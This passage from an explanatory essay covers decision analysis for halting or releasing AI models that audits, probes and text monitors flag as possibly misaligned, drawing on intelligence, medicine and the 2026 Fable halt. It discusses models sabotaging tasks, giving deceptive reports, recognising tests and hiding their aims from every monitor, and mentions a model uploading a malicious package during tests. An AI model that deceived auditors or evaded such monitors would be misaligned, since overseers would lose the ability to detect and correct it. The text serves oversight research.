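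In the worked case, suppose a committee considers a wrong halt and a wrong release equally bad, so it halts a model only when misalignment is more likely than not. After one flag, the probability of misalignment is 23%, so the committee releases all 1,000 imaginary models and makes 20 errors. It then receives a second audit that merely repeats the first, and mistakes it for independent evidence. It now believes the probability is 82% and halts all 64 flagged models. This produces 49 wrong halts and leaves 5 wrong releases, a total of 54 errors, which is nearly three times as many as before.

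### A hundred reports from one source

The "Curveball" case is a famous example of overlapping evidence. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed on his statements, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency turned them into almost 100 reports. Every report depended on the honesty of the same man, though together they looked like a large body of evidence.

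In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that other sources supported Curveball's account. One of them was an Iraqi major whose story was included in the speech even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled him a fabricator. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no laboratories like those Curveball had described. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made them up.

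Suppose, as an invented example, that such a report is twice as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that they exist by 2^10, or 1,024, but ten reports from one man who is either truthful in all of them or lying in all of them would multiply those odds by only 2.

An alignment audit can also make findings look more independent than they are. It might list a probe's alarm, an activation oracle's description and an investigator's suspicion as three findings, when the investigator became suspicious only after seeing the other two. Auditors can reduce this problem by recording each judgement before sharing it and noting which evidence each person had seen. These precautions don't help if two methods fail for the same underlying reason, just as the Iraqi major's story shows that two people with similar motives can tell the same false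 story without copying each other.

### Do internal and external tests make different mistakes?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability is mainly useful as one imperfect layer among several. He was responding to the view that only interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable, because a capable deceptive model can give whatever answers people want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder.

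Nanda replied that interpretability has serious problems of its own. The tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Finding signs of deception is also easier than ruling it out, since a researcher who understood 99% of a model could still have missed the part that matters. He expected neither internal nor behavioural methods to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, though he allowed that large numbers of AI researchers might change this. He still thought an internal signal no more accurate than a behavioural test would add useful evidence if its errors were different.

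The arithmetic supports his doubts about ruling out deception. With the invented audit, it would take six independent clearances to bring a 2% prior below 1 in 100,000, and six independent methods would be hard to find. If 5% of misaligned models hide their aims in a way that defeats every available method, no number of clearances could bring the probability below about 0.1%.

Experiments are needed to find out whether two methods make different errors, because comparing their accuracy doesn't show this. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors on Qwen3.5-397B in BashArena, the probe caught 73% of sabotage steps and the text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%. If the probe also caught everything that Haiku caught, using both would catch only 73%. If their misses were independent, the pair would catch about 82%. If Haiku caught every step that the probe missed, the pair would catch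 100%.

The most direct evidence for combining methods comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to extract forbidden information from a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe's ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the better text classifier's ranking than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. Averaging the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. Both results held even though the probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of data.

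Anthropic then built a production system on this basis. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier, and the system combines both scores. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. These results are good, but they concern jailbreaks, where the user is trying to get past the safeguards. A misaligned model might hide its aims from both methods at once.

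Work on hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) supports the same conclusion. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.864 for a text-based detector, 0.894 for a probe, and 0.924 for the two combined. The gain from combining them was largest on summaries, where the text detector was weakest, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.746. But, as in AgentDecept, the probe reads the activations of a separate model, so this is not evidence about what can be learned from a model's own internals.

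Two text methods can also complement each other. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a correlation of only 0.41 between the scores of its word-frequency detector and those of a language-model judge. Each caught false successes that the other missed. But combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855, so a fairly low correlation does not guarantee much improvement.

Gao's results for agent and other language-model tasks are mixed. The table shows the share of cases that a text-based monitor caught before and after Gao added activations, with thresholds intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

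| What the monitor looks for | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 38% | 64% |
| Coming refusals by the model | 61% | 72% |
| Agents about to follow planted instructions | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

With a 10% allowance on the last task, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught exactly the same cases. The gain from combining was largest where the text monitor was simplest and used only the words of the request. The other two text monitors also used a language model's forecasts of what would happen. A developer should therefore test a probe against the best text monitor available, or it may credit the probe with catching cases that a better text monitor would also have caught.

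Gao also gives a theoretical reason for caution, which is that the text a fixed model processes completely determines its activations. An ideal observer with the full text and unlimited computing power could therefore work out anything a probe could detect. In practice no monitor is ideal, and a probe may need much less computation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several studies found internal access less helpful than researchers had hoped when the answer was already clear from the transcript.

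That argument is weaker when the question is whether a new model is misaligned, because the model itself is then the unknown. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms, two of which gave the same denial, truthfully in one case and falsely in the other. The probe told these two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which would have been impossible from the text alone. Across all eight organisms, however, the models' own yes-or-no leanings were about as informative as the probe.

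Different probes can make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined probes on different language models that classify claims as true or false. Errors were less correlated on average when the two models came from different families, but the difference was much less clear among models of similar size. The shared errors were at least partly predictable. On one dataset, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of the claims that both probes labeled true would have found 77.8% of the false ones. An auditor with limited time could use a method like this to decide which agreements to check first.

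Together, the experiments support Nanda's argument for easily measured tasks such as stopping jailbreaks. They leave it largely untested for models that hide dangerous aims, because researchers lack the confirmed cases needed to count how often both methods miss the same one. A developer should therefore give a second method some weight when it agrees with the first, but less than multiplying the two results as if their errors were independent would imply.

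### What else could explain an alarm?

Before combining an alarm with other evidence, the developer has to work out what caused it. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, and the CIA veteran Richards Heuer proposed an approach to it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation and look for evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations just as well.

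Heuer's central idea is diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause a fever. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, so it supports none of them over the others.

The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* turns this idea into an eight-step method. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. For each row, they judge how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, and they discard rows that don't help distinguish the hypotheses. They then work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best. Finally, they check how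 far the conclusion depends on a few items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and list future events that would change the assessment.

Suppose that an agent in an audit plays a fraud investigator at a fictional company. It reports that it has checked all 40 invoices, and a probe flags the report as deceptive. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Deception: the model knows that the report is false and wants the user to believe it.
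- Role-play: the model is speaking as a character and isn't trying to mislead the real user.
- Detector fault: the model believes its report, and the probe is reacting to something else, such as the subject of fraud.
- Test recognition: the model takes the task for a test and treats the report as a formality, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Heuer allows analysts to fill the matrix with probabilities. Each cell then gives the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The numbers below are invented. The first row gives the share of earlier alarms that had each cause.

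| | Deception | Role-play | Detector fault | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier alarms | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| A text from a natural language autoencoder mentions concealment | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The log shows that the agent opened only 25 invoices | 90% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| The alarm remains when researchers remove the fictional role | 80% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
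| The alarm also remains when they make the task look real | 80% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Probability after all the evidence | 58% | 14% | 22% | 6% |

The text about concealment has no diagnostic value, even though it looks the most sinister. A model investigating fraud would represent concealment under any of the hypotheses. The ordinary facts in the log are much more useful. To get the last row, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each column and divides each product by the sum of the four products. For deception, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.046, and the four products add up to about 0.08, which gives 58%.

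Correlated evidence can mislead the analyst here as well. If a faulty probe still raises an alarm after one change to the prompt, it will probably do so after another, so the last item has a higher probability under detector fault (90%) than the one before it (60%). A model might also recognise a test and deceive the testers, and the analyst would need a fifth hypothesis to cover that possibility.

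Heuer warns against dismissing deception for lack of evidence, because a well-planned deception would leave little to find. He recommends keeping an unproven hypothesis under consideration until evidence disproves it. He also suggests noting how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence. In this example, the model could normally fake its written explanation more easily than the log.

### Does the method help analysts?

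In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested Heuer's method on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to learn the method in a half-day session. All the analysts then tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent, gave the correct answer a probability of 46%.

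The method made almost no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of 24 untrained ones (33%). Guessing would have got 25%. The training did have other effects:

| | Trained analysts | Untrained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 12% | 52% |
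| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 80% | 19% |

Only a fifth of the trained analysts followed the instruction to rely solely on evidence against each hypothesis. The trained group also scored the clues less consistently than the untrained group. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the same trained analysts' probability estimates were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the untrained group's.

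The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the puzzle was much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Their results are still a poor basis for asking audit teams to adopt the method unchanged.

Neglecting base rates is the most serious problem for alignment audits. Counting the evidence against each hypothesis in the matrix above would rank deception first, because only its column has no low number, and would leave the other three tied. The ranking would be the same if deception had caused 1% of earlier alarms instead of 10%. But at 1%, if the other three causes kept their relative shares, the probability of deception by Bayes' rule would be about 11%, and detector fault would be the most likely explanation, at about 46%. Auditors would do better to keep Heuer's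 list of rival explanations and his question about diagnosticity, but replace the counting with Bayes' rule.

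## The costs of a wrong halt and a wrong release

Whether a developer should halt a model that has a 23% chance of being misaligned depends on how bad a wrong halt and a wrong release would each be. The committee whose members had different priors assumed that it should halt above 10%, but a developer can calculate this action threshold from the losses that the two mistakes would cause.

### The action threshold

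Let p be the probability of misalignment once the developer has considered all the evidence. Let R be the loss from releasing a misaligned model and H the loss from halting a sound one. Each loss is the amount by which the wrong decision turns out worse than the right one would have, so a correct decision has a loss of zero. The expected losses are:

release: p × R

halt: (1 − p) × H

Halting has the lower expected loss when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × H. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × R gives p/(1 − p) > H/R. The left side is the odds of misalignment, and the right side is 1 divided by the loss ratio, r = R/H. Turning the odds back into a probability gives the rule:

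halt when p > 1/(1 + r)

The table applies this rule to the worked case, with its invented audit and 2% prior.

| Loss ratio | Action threshold | Model flagged (23%) | Model cleared (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Release | Release |
| 20 | 4.8% | Halt | Release |
| 100 | 1% | Halt | Release |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Halt | Halt |

The audit affects the decision only if the loss ratio is between about 3.3 and 186. If the ratio is lower, the developer should release even a flagged model, and if it is higher, the developer should halt even a cleared one. Two managers who put the ratio at 10 and 100 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because they would act on this audit in the same way. The committee's 10% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 9.

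The rule comes from medicine. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed doctors how to calculate the probability of disease above which they should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added thresholds for ordering another test first. Treating a healthy patient is like halting a sound model, and failing to treat a sick one is like releasing a misaligned model. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the balance between these harms is usually subjective and varies among doctors and patients. Developers will disagree about it too, and they have less experience with the outcomes than doctors do.

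### Choosing a detector's cutoff

The same losses determine how sensitive a detector should be. Suppose a small reduction in its cutoff raises the false-positive rate by f and the sensitivity by s. Among the 1,000 models of the worked case, 980 are sound and 20 are misaligned, so the change adds a loss of 980 × f × H and avoids a loss of 20 × s × R. It is worth making as long as

s/f > (980/20) × (H/R) = 49/r

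The ratio s/f is the slope of the ROC curve at the cutoff. The developer should keep lowering the cutoff until that slope falls to the prior odds of soundness divided by the loss ratio. With prior odds of 49 to 1 and a loss ratio of 20, that slope is 49/20, or 2.45.

This is the slope of the curve, which differs from the slope of the straight line that gives the likelihood ratio of a flag (15 in the worked case). A score exactly at the best cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 2.45. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 1/49 gives odds of 1/20, which equals the action threshold.

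In an invented example, the audit has three settings. The strict setting flags 50% of misaligned models and 2% of sound ones, the standard setting flags the usual 75% and 5%, and the loose setting flags 85% and 12%. Moving from strict to standard adds 25 points of sensitivity and 3 points of false positives, a slope of 8.3. Moving from standard to loose adds 10 points of sensitivity and 7 points of false positives, a slope of 1.4. At a loss ratio of 20, the best slope is 2.45, which lies between these two, so the standard setting is best. At a ratio of 100, the best slope is 0.49, which is below both, so the developer should choose the loose setting.

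McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* that a doctor may need a different cutoff to minimise harm to health than to minimise financial costs. Likewise, a developer that counts only its own losses will require stronger evidence before halting a system than one that also counts harm to the public.

Anthropic faced a similar choice with the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets such classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the false alarms would frustrate users. These classifiers judge single requests for misuse, so each false alarm blocks only one answer. A developer deciding whether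 to halt a whole model can't simply copy the setting, because a false alarm there does far more harm.

### Deciding without an agreed loss ratio

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an approach in 1933 that requires neither a prior nor a loss ratio. The tester sets a maximum for one error rate and then minimises the other. Researchers who report how many lies a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate are using this approach. A developer could instead require an audit to catch at least 95% of misaligned models and then minimise false alarms.

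A cap on false positives is easy to state and check, but it amounts to a judgement about losses. If the developer in the worked case caps false positives at 2%, it will use the strict setting, which is the best of the three only if a wrong release is between about 2 and 6 times as bad as a wrong halt. A developer that thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad would contradict itself by choosing that cap. The custom of testing deception probes at a 1% false positive rate is useful for comparing probes, but it is no reason to use the same cap when deciding whether to halt a model.

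Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, compares tests over a range of action thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, which in the terms used here is:

net benefit = sensitivity × prior − false-positive rate × (1 − prior) × 1/r

Net benefit counts correct halts and subtracts wrong ones, after dividing the wrong ones by the loss ratio. In the worked case at a loss ratio of 20, the standard setting produces 15 correct halts and 49 wrong ones per 1,000 models, so its net benefit is 15 − 49/20, or about 12.6 correct halts. The next table gives the net benefit of all three invented settings and of halting every model. Releasing every model always has a net benefit of zero.

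| Loss ratio | Strict | Standard | Loose | Halt every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −9.5 | −41.8 | −470 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 11.1 | −29 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

A decision curve plots these figures against the action threshold. Comparing an audit with halting every model or none is especially useful, because an accurate audit can still do worse than one of those simple policies. At a ratio of 1,000, the developer would do better to halt every model than to rely on any of the three settings.

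*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed it in an 1884 note on tornado forecasts. It also points out that the profit and loss are unknown in most applications, which is a good reason to show results for many ratios of the two. But the calculation still needs a prior. Medical researchers can often get one from the patients in their study, while an AI developer would have to draw a separate curve for each prior it considers plausible.

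### What a halt costs

Halting a sound model deprives people of whatever it would have done better than existing models, such as writing software or helping with medical research. The developer loses revenue, and its staff lose a tool for their own work, including safety research. These losses grow with the length of the halt and shrink if users have a good substitute.

A halt in June 2026 gives some idea of the size of these costs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, on 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions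 on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also tied the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Neither interpretability evidence nor suspicion of misalignment caused the halt. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic thinks the halt was a mistake. It found that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the halt is evidence about costs whether or not the government was right.

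Users lost access for 19 days to a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The financial cost is less clear. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share-sale prospectus that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm". This warning discloses a risk to investors and does not quantify a loss. Anthropic also warned of material revenue losses, but in connection with the government's actions against the company in February.

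In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecaster at the company FutureSearch estimated the ban's effect on Anthropic's finances. The median forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after going public hardly changed, but the pessimistic end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. The ban also lowered the estimated chance of a share sale by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks before the median forecast date.

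These are one forecaster's estimates, but the change was plausibly small because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product, Claude Code, ran on other models that the order did not affect. A developer with no good substitute, or one whose halt lasted a year, would lose more. Stopping a model before release should also disrupt customers less than withdrawing one they already use.

Some of the disruption continued after the halt ended. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Even if the original finding was as minor as Anthropic maintains, users are still having harmless requests refused because of it.

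A halt also affects competitors. An article in Fortune (2026) suggested that the ban might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model, and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. Both suggestions were speculative and concerned a government order. A voluntary halt might simply give rivals an opportunity. If a rival then released an equally dangerous model, the halt would prevent less harm, so the developer should reduce its estimate of R, but not to zero, because a second dangerous model can add to the harm done by the first.

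False alarms can make people ignore later ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In the worked case, the developer halts more than three sound models for each misaligned one. If its managers responded by ignoring half of all later flags, the audit's effective sensitivity would fall from 75% to 37.5%. A developer should count this loss among the harms of a wrong halt. It can reduce the loss by telling managers in advance that most flags will be false, and that it will halt anyway because a wrong release would be much worse.

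### What a wrong release costs

The loss from releasing a misaligned model depends first on what the model could do. An assistant that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent that can run code, spend money or change the systems that train its successors. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed, and a model with worse aims and more access could do far more damage.

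Harm from a model can also spread quickly, because every copy has the same weights. A situation that triggers a fault in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. One bad employee rarely has thousands of colleagues who are bad in the same way, but a developer that releases a misaligned model has to expect every copy to be misaligned in the same way.

A wrong release is worse if no one can undo the harm. A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs the model on its own servers. In the June halt, Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and announced the shutdown the same day. It could not have shut the model down if it had published the weights for anyone to download. Switching off a model also doesn't restore deleted data or bring back weights that the model has already copied elsewhere.

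Suppose, as an invented example, that a wrong halt causes a loss of 1, and a wrong release causes a loss of 10 if the developer notices the problem and withdraws the model quickly, or 210 if it doesn't. With a 95% chance of quick withdrawal, the expected loss from a wrong release is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 210 = 20. More than half of that comes from the 5% chance that the developer doesn't withdraw the model quickly. If the developer publishes the weights and can't withdraw the model at all, the loss is 210 and the action threshold falls from 4.8% to less than 0.5%. A model that the audit has cleared but that still has a 0.53% chance of being misaligned would then be just above the threshold, so the developer could offer it through its own servers but should not publish the weights.

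The two errors often harm different people. The developer bears most of the revenue loss from a halt, while much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people who have no say in the decision. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the loss ratio and set the action threshold too high.

### Options between release and halt

A developer with more than two options can estimate the loss from each option if the model is misaligned and if it is sound, then weight those two losses by the probability of each case. All numbers in the next table are invented, and a wrong halt again has a loss of 1 and a wrong release a loss of 20. The last three columns give the expected loss at the probabilities from the worked case.

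| Action | Loss if misaligned | Loss if sound | Cleared (0.5%) | No audit (2%) | Flagged (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 20 | 0 | **0.11** | 0.40 | 4.69 |
| Restricted release | 12 | 0.1 | 0.16 | **0.34** | 2.89 |
| Internal use only | 10 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 2.65 |
| Retrain, then release | 2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | **0.74** |
| Halt | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

With these numbers, the developer should release a model that the audit has cleared, restrict one that it has not audited, and retrain one that the audit has flagged. Internal use is never the best option because it gives up 40% of the benefits of release but still exposes the developer's own systems to the model. A developer would need a specific reason to choose it, such as close monitoring that it could not impose on customers.

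The case for retraining is fragile. Its loss of 2 is based on a 10% chance that retraining only hides the fault and the developer then releases the model, for a loss of 20. If that chance were 11%, halting would be better. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so the developer should probably treat retraining and halting as equally good here, and should not release the retrained model without a new audit.

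### What delegation models prove

Two recent theoretical papers examine when someone should rely on a capable system whose aims may differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who can make a decision or delegate it to an AI system. The choice depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options and problems are available to it (its "reach").

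One proof shows that delegating every possible decision to an AI system is rational only if the system is almost perfectly aligned with the person delegating. If that person learned exactly what the system believed and wanted, and then preferred one action to another, the system would have to share that preference. Few people could be that confident about any AI system, or even about another person.

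Delegating a particular kind of decision is less demanding, and better information or more options can make up for some misalignment. In one of the paper's examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and Alice gets 2 on average by always opening it. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain before he decides, but opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her. If Bob shared her aims, his information would raise her average to 2.33. His bias reduces it to 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself.

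In another example, Alice has three boxes and averages 0.67 per box by opening only those worth opening. Bob can also reach two much better boxes and averages 1.9. He could keep 1 for himself each time and still leave Alice better off.

The second example supports using an imperfectly aligned system for a limited purpose, but only where its worst options are also limited. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can make matters much worse, and that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A general release is more like delegating every decision than like Bob's boxes, because the developer can't list in advance what users will ask for, and a dangerously misaligned model might not stay within its assigned task.

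In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who wants an AI system's help choosing which patients to treat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, -1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. An aligned system reports the truth, while a misaligned one does as much harm as it can without contradicting what the designer already knows. The designer can limit the harm by controlling which facts about patients the system sees.

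Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer reveals a fact that singles out 10% of all patients. At best, everyone in that 10% needs treatment, and at worst nobody does. The system can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which the designer knows is impossible. Singling out 20% instead would double both the possible gain and the possible harm.

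As the two grow together, partial trust is no better than the better of full trust and no trust. If the designer weights the best and worst cases by the probability of alignment and misalignment, full trust is best below a 50% chance of misalignment and no trust is best above it. This matches the action threshold, which is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, when the two losses are equal. If needless treatment did 20 times as much harm as correct treatment did good, the threshold would be 4.8%.

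Partial trust can be best when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, because in that range a misaligned system that sees more has more ways to lie convincingly. If 40% need treatment, the designer should trust the system fully when the chance of misalignment is below 33%, limit its influence between 33% and 50%, and ignore it above 50%.

This result helps in judging restricted releases. Offering a model to a tenth of customers, which cuts both the benefits and the possible harm to a tenth, can't have a lower expected loss than the better of full release and a halt. A restriction is worthwhile on these grounds only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, for example by keeping the model away from power grids while still letting it edit documents. A small first release may also reveal problems, but neither of these calculations includes the value of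 that information.

### When one outcome is catastrophic

All these calculations require a probability and a loss. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe that no one has experienced, both are poorly known, and small differences between guesses can decide the result. For example, if 5% of misaligned models could evade every available test, clean results could never lower a 2% prior probability of misalignment below about 0.1%, so a developer with a loss ratio above 1,000 could never release a model.

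Some people think developers should stop relying on expected loss in such cases. The simplest alternative is maximin, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. If the worst result of release is a catastrophe and the worst result of a halt is lost revenue, a developer that follows maximin will always halt. Precautionary principles are usually less strict. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

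The economist John Harsanyi gave a counterexample to maximin in 1975. A New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, but can take the Chicago job only by flying there. Since the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, and by the same reasoning it would forbid ever crossing a road.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution, because every option carries some risk. Halting an AI model might delay a medical treatment or leave the field to a less careful company. Anthropic raised a practical version of this objection in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It argued that if governments withdrew models over any narrow way around their safeguards, they would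 "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading developers, since probably no model is immune.

Defenders of precaution have replied by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable and realistic outcomes under the other options. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet these conditions, because people know roughly how rarely planes crash and care a great deal about having a better job. Daniel Steel adds in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version would forbid, so it can't justify a halt that carries its own realistic risk of catastrophe.

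These replies answer the charge that precaution forbids everything, but they leave a developer with difficult judgements. Developers lack reliable probabilities of dangerous misalignment, but whether people should care little about a new model's benefits depends on what they would lose without it and for how long. Gardiner's conditions are much easier to meet for a delay of a few weeks, when an older model can do most of the same tasks, than for a permanent ban on a model that could help cure diseases.

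In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised a compromise that still uses probabilities but allows a range of them. The developer calculates each action's expected loss under the least favourable probability in the range, then chooses the action with the lowest result. Suppose, with the invented audit and a loss ratio of 20, that the developer thinks any prior from 0.1% to 20% is plausible. After a clearance, the highest posterior is about 6%, so the worst expected loss is about 1.2 for release and about 1 for halting, and the developer should halt. If the developer can justify lowering the top of the prior range to 10%, the worst expected loss of release falls to about 0.6, and it should release the model.

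Evidence can therefore change the decision under this rule, but not under strict maximin. How well the rule works still depends on the range of priors, and a developer eager to release could leave out those that favor halting. The developer should fix the range and the loss ratio before seeing the audit result, and explain why it excluded any higher values.

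## When to release, test further or halt

A developer that knows its action threshold can also work out whether another test is worth running. A test takes staff time and delays the release, so it is justified only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does.

Even an accurate test can fail this condition. In an example from the National Academies Press, a patient with angina (chest pain) has a 90% chance of heart disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise that to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient either way, so the test would not affect treatment. If the doctor's threshold were 80%, a normal result would change the decision.

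In the worked case, the developer has no reason to pay for the hypothetical audit if the loss ratio is below about 3.3 or above about 186, because no result would change its decision.

Ronald Howard built a theory on this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's earlier theory of communication measures information by probability alone. If someone is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard wanted a measure that also included the consequences. The value of information is the expected loss from the best action without it, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker sees it before acting.

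### What the audit is worth

Take a wrong halt as one unit of loss and a wrong release as 20. Without an audit, the developer should release the model, with an expected loss of 0.40 compared with 0.98 for a halt. With the audit, it halts a flagged model and releases a cleared one, and can still make two kinds of error:

wrong release: 0.02 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.100

wrong halt: 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.049

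The total is 0.149, so the audit is worth 0.40 − 0.149 = 0.251 units, about a quarter of the loss from a wrong halt.

Howard also asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant who is always right. Here, perfect information would remove the whole expected loss, so it would be worth 0.40 units, and no real test can be worth more. The developer can therefore reject any test that costs more than that without assessing its accuracy.

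The next table repeats the calculation for other loss ratios.

| Loss ratio | Best action without the audit | Value of the audit | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Release | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20 | Release | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 49 | Either | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 100 | Halt | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | Halt | 0 | 0.98 |

The audit is worth most at a ratio of 49, where the developer would otherwise have no reason to prefer one action over the other. At a ratio of 1,000, the audit is worth nothing, but perfect information would still be worth almost a full unit. A developer in that position should look for a more sensitive audit.

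The largest uncertainty is not always the one most worth resolving. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Likewise, an auditor may be very unsure what an internal feature represents, but finding out has no value for the release decision if no answer would change that decision.

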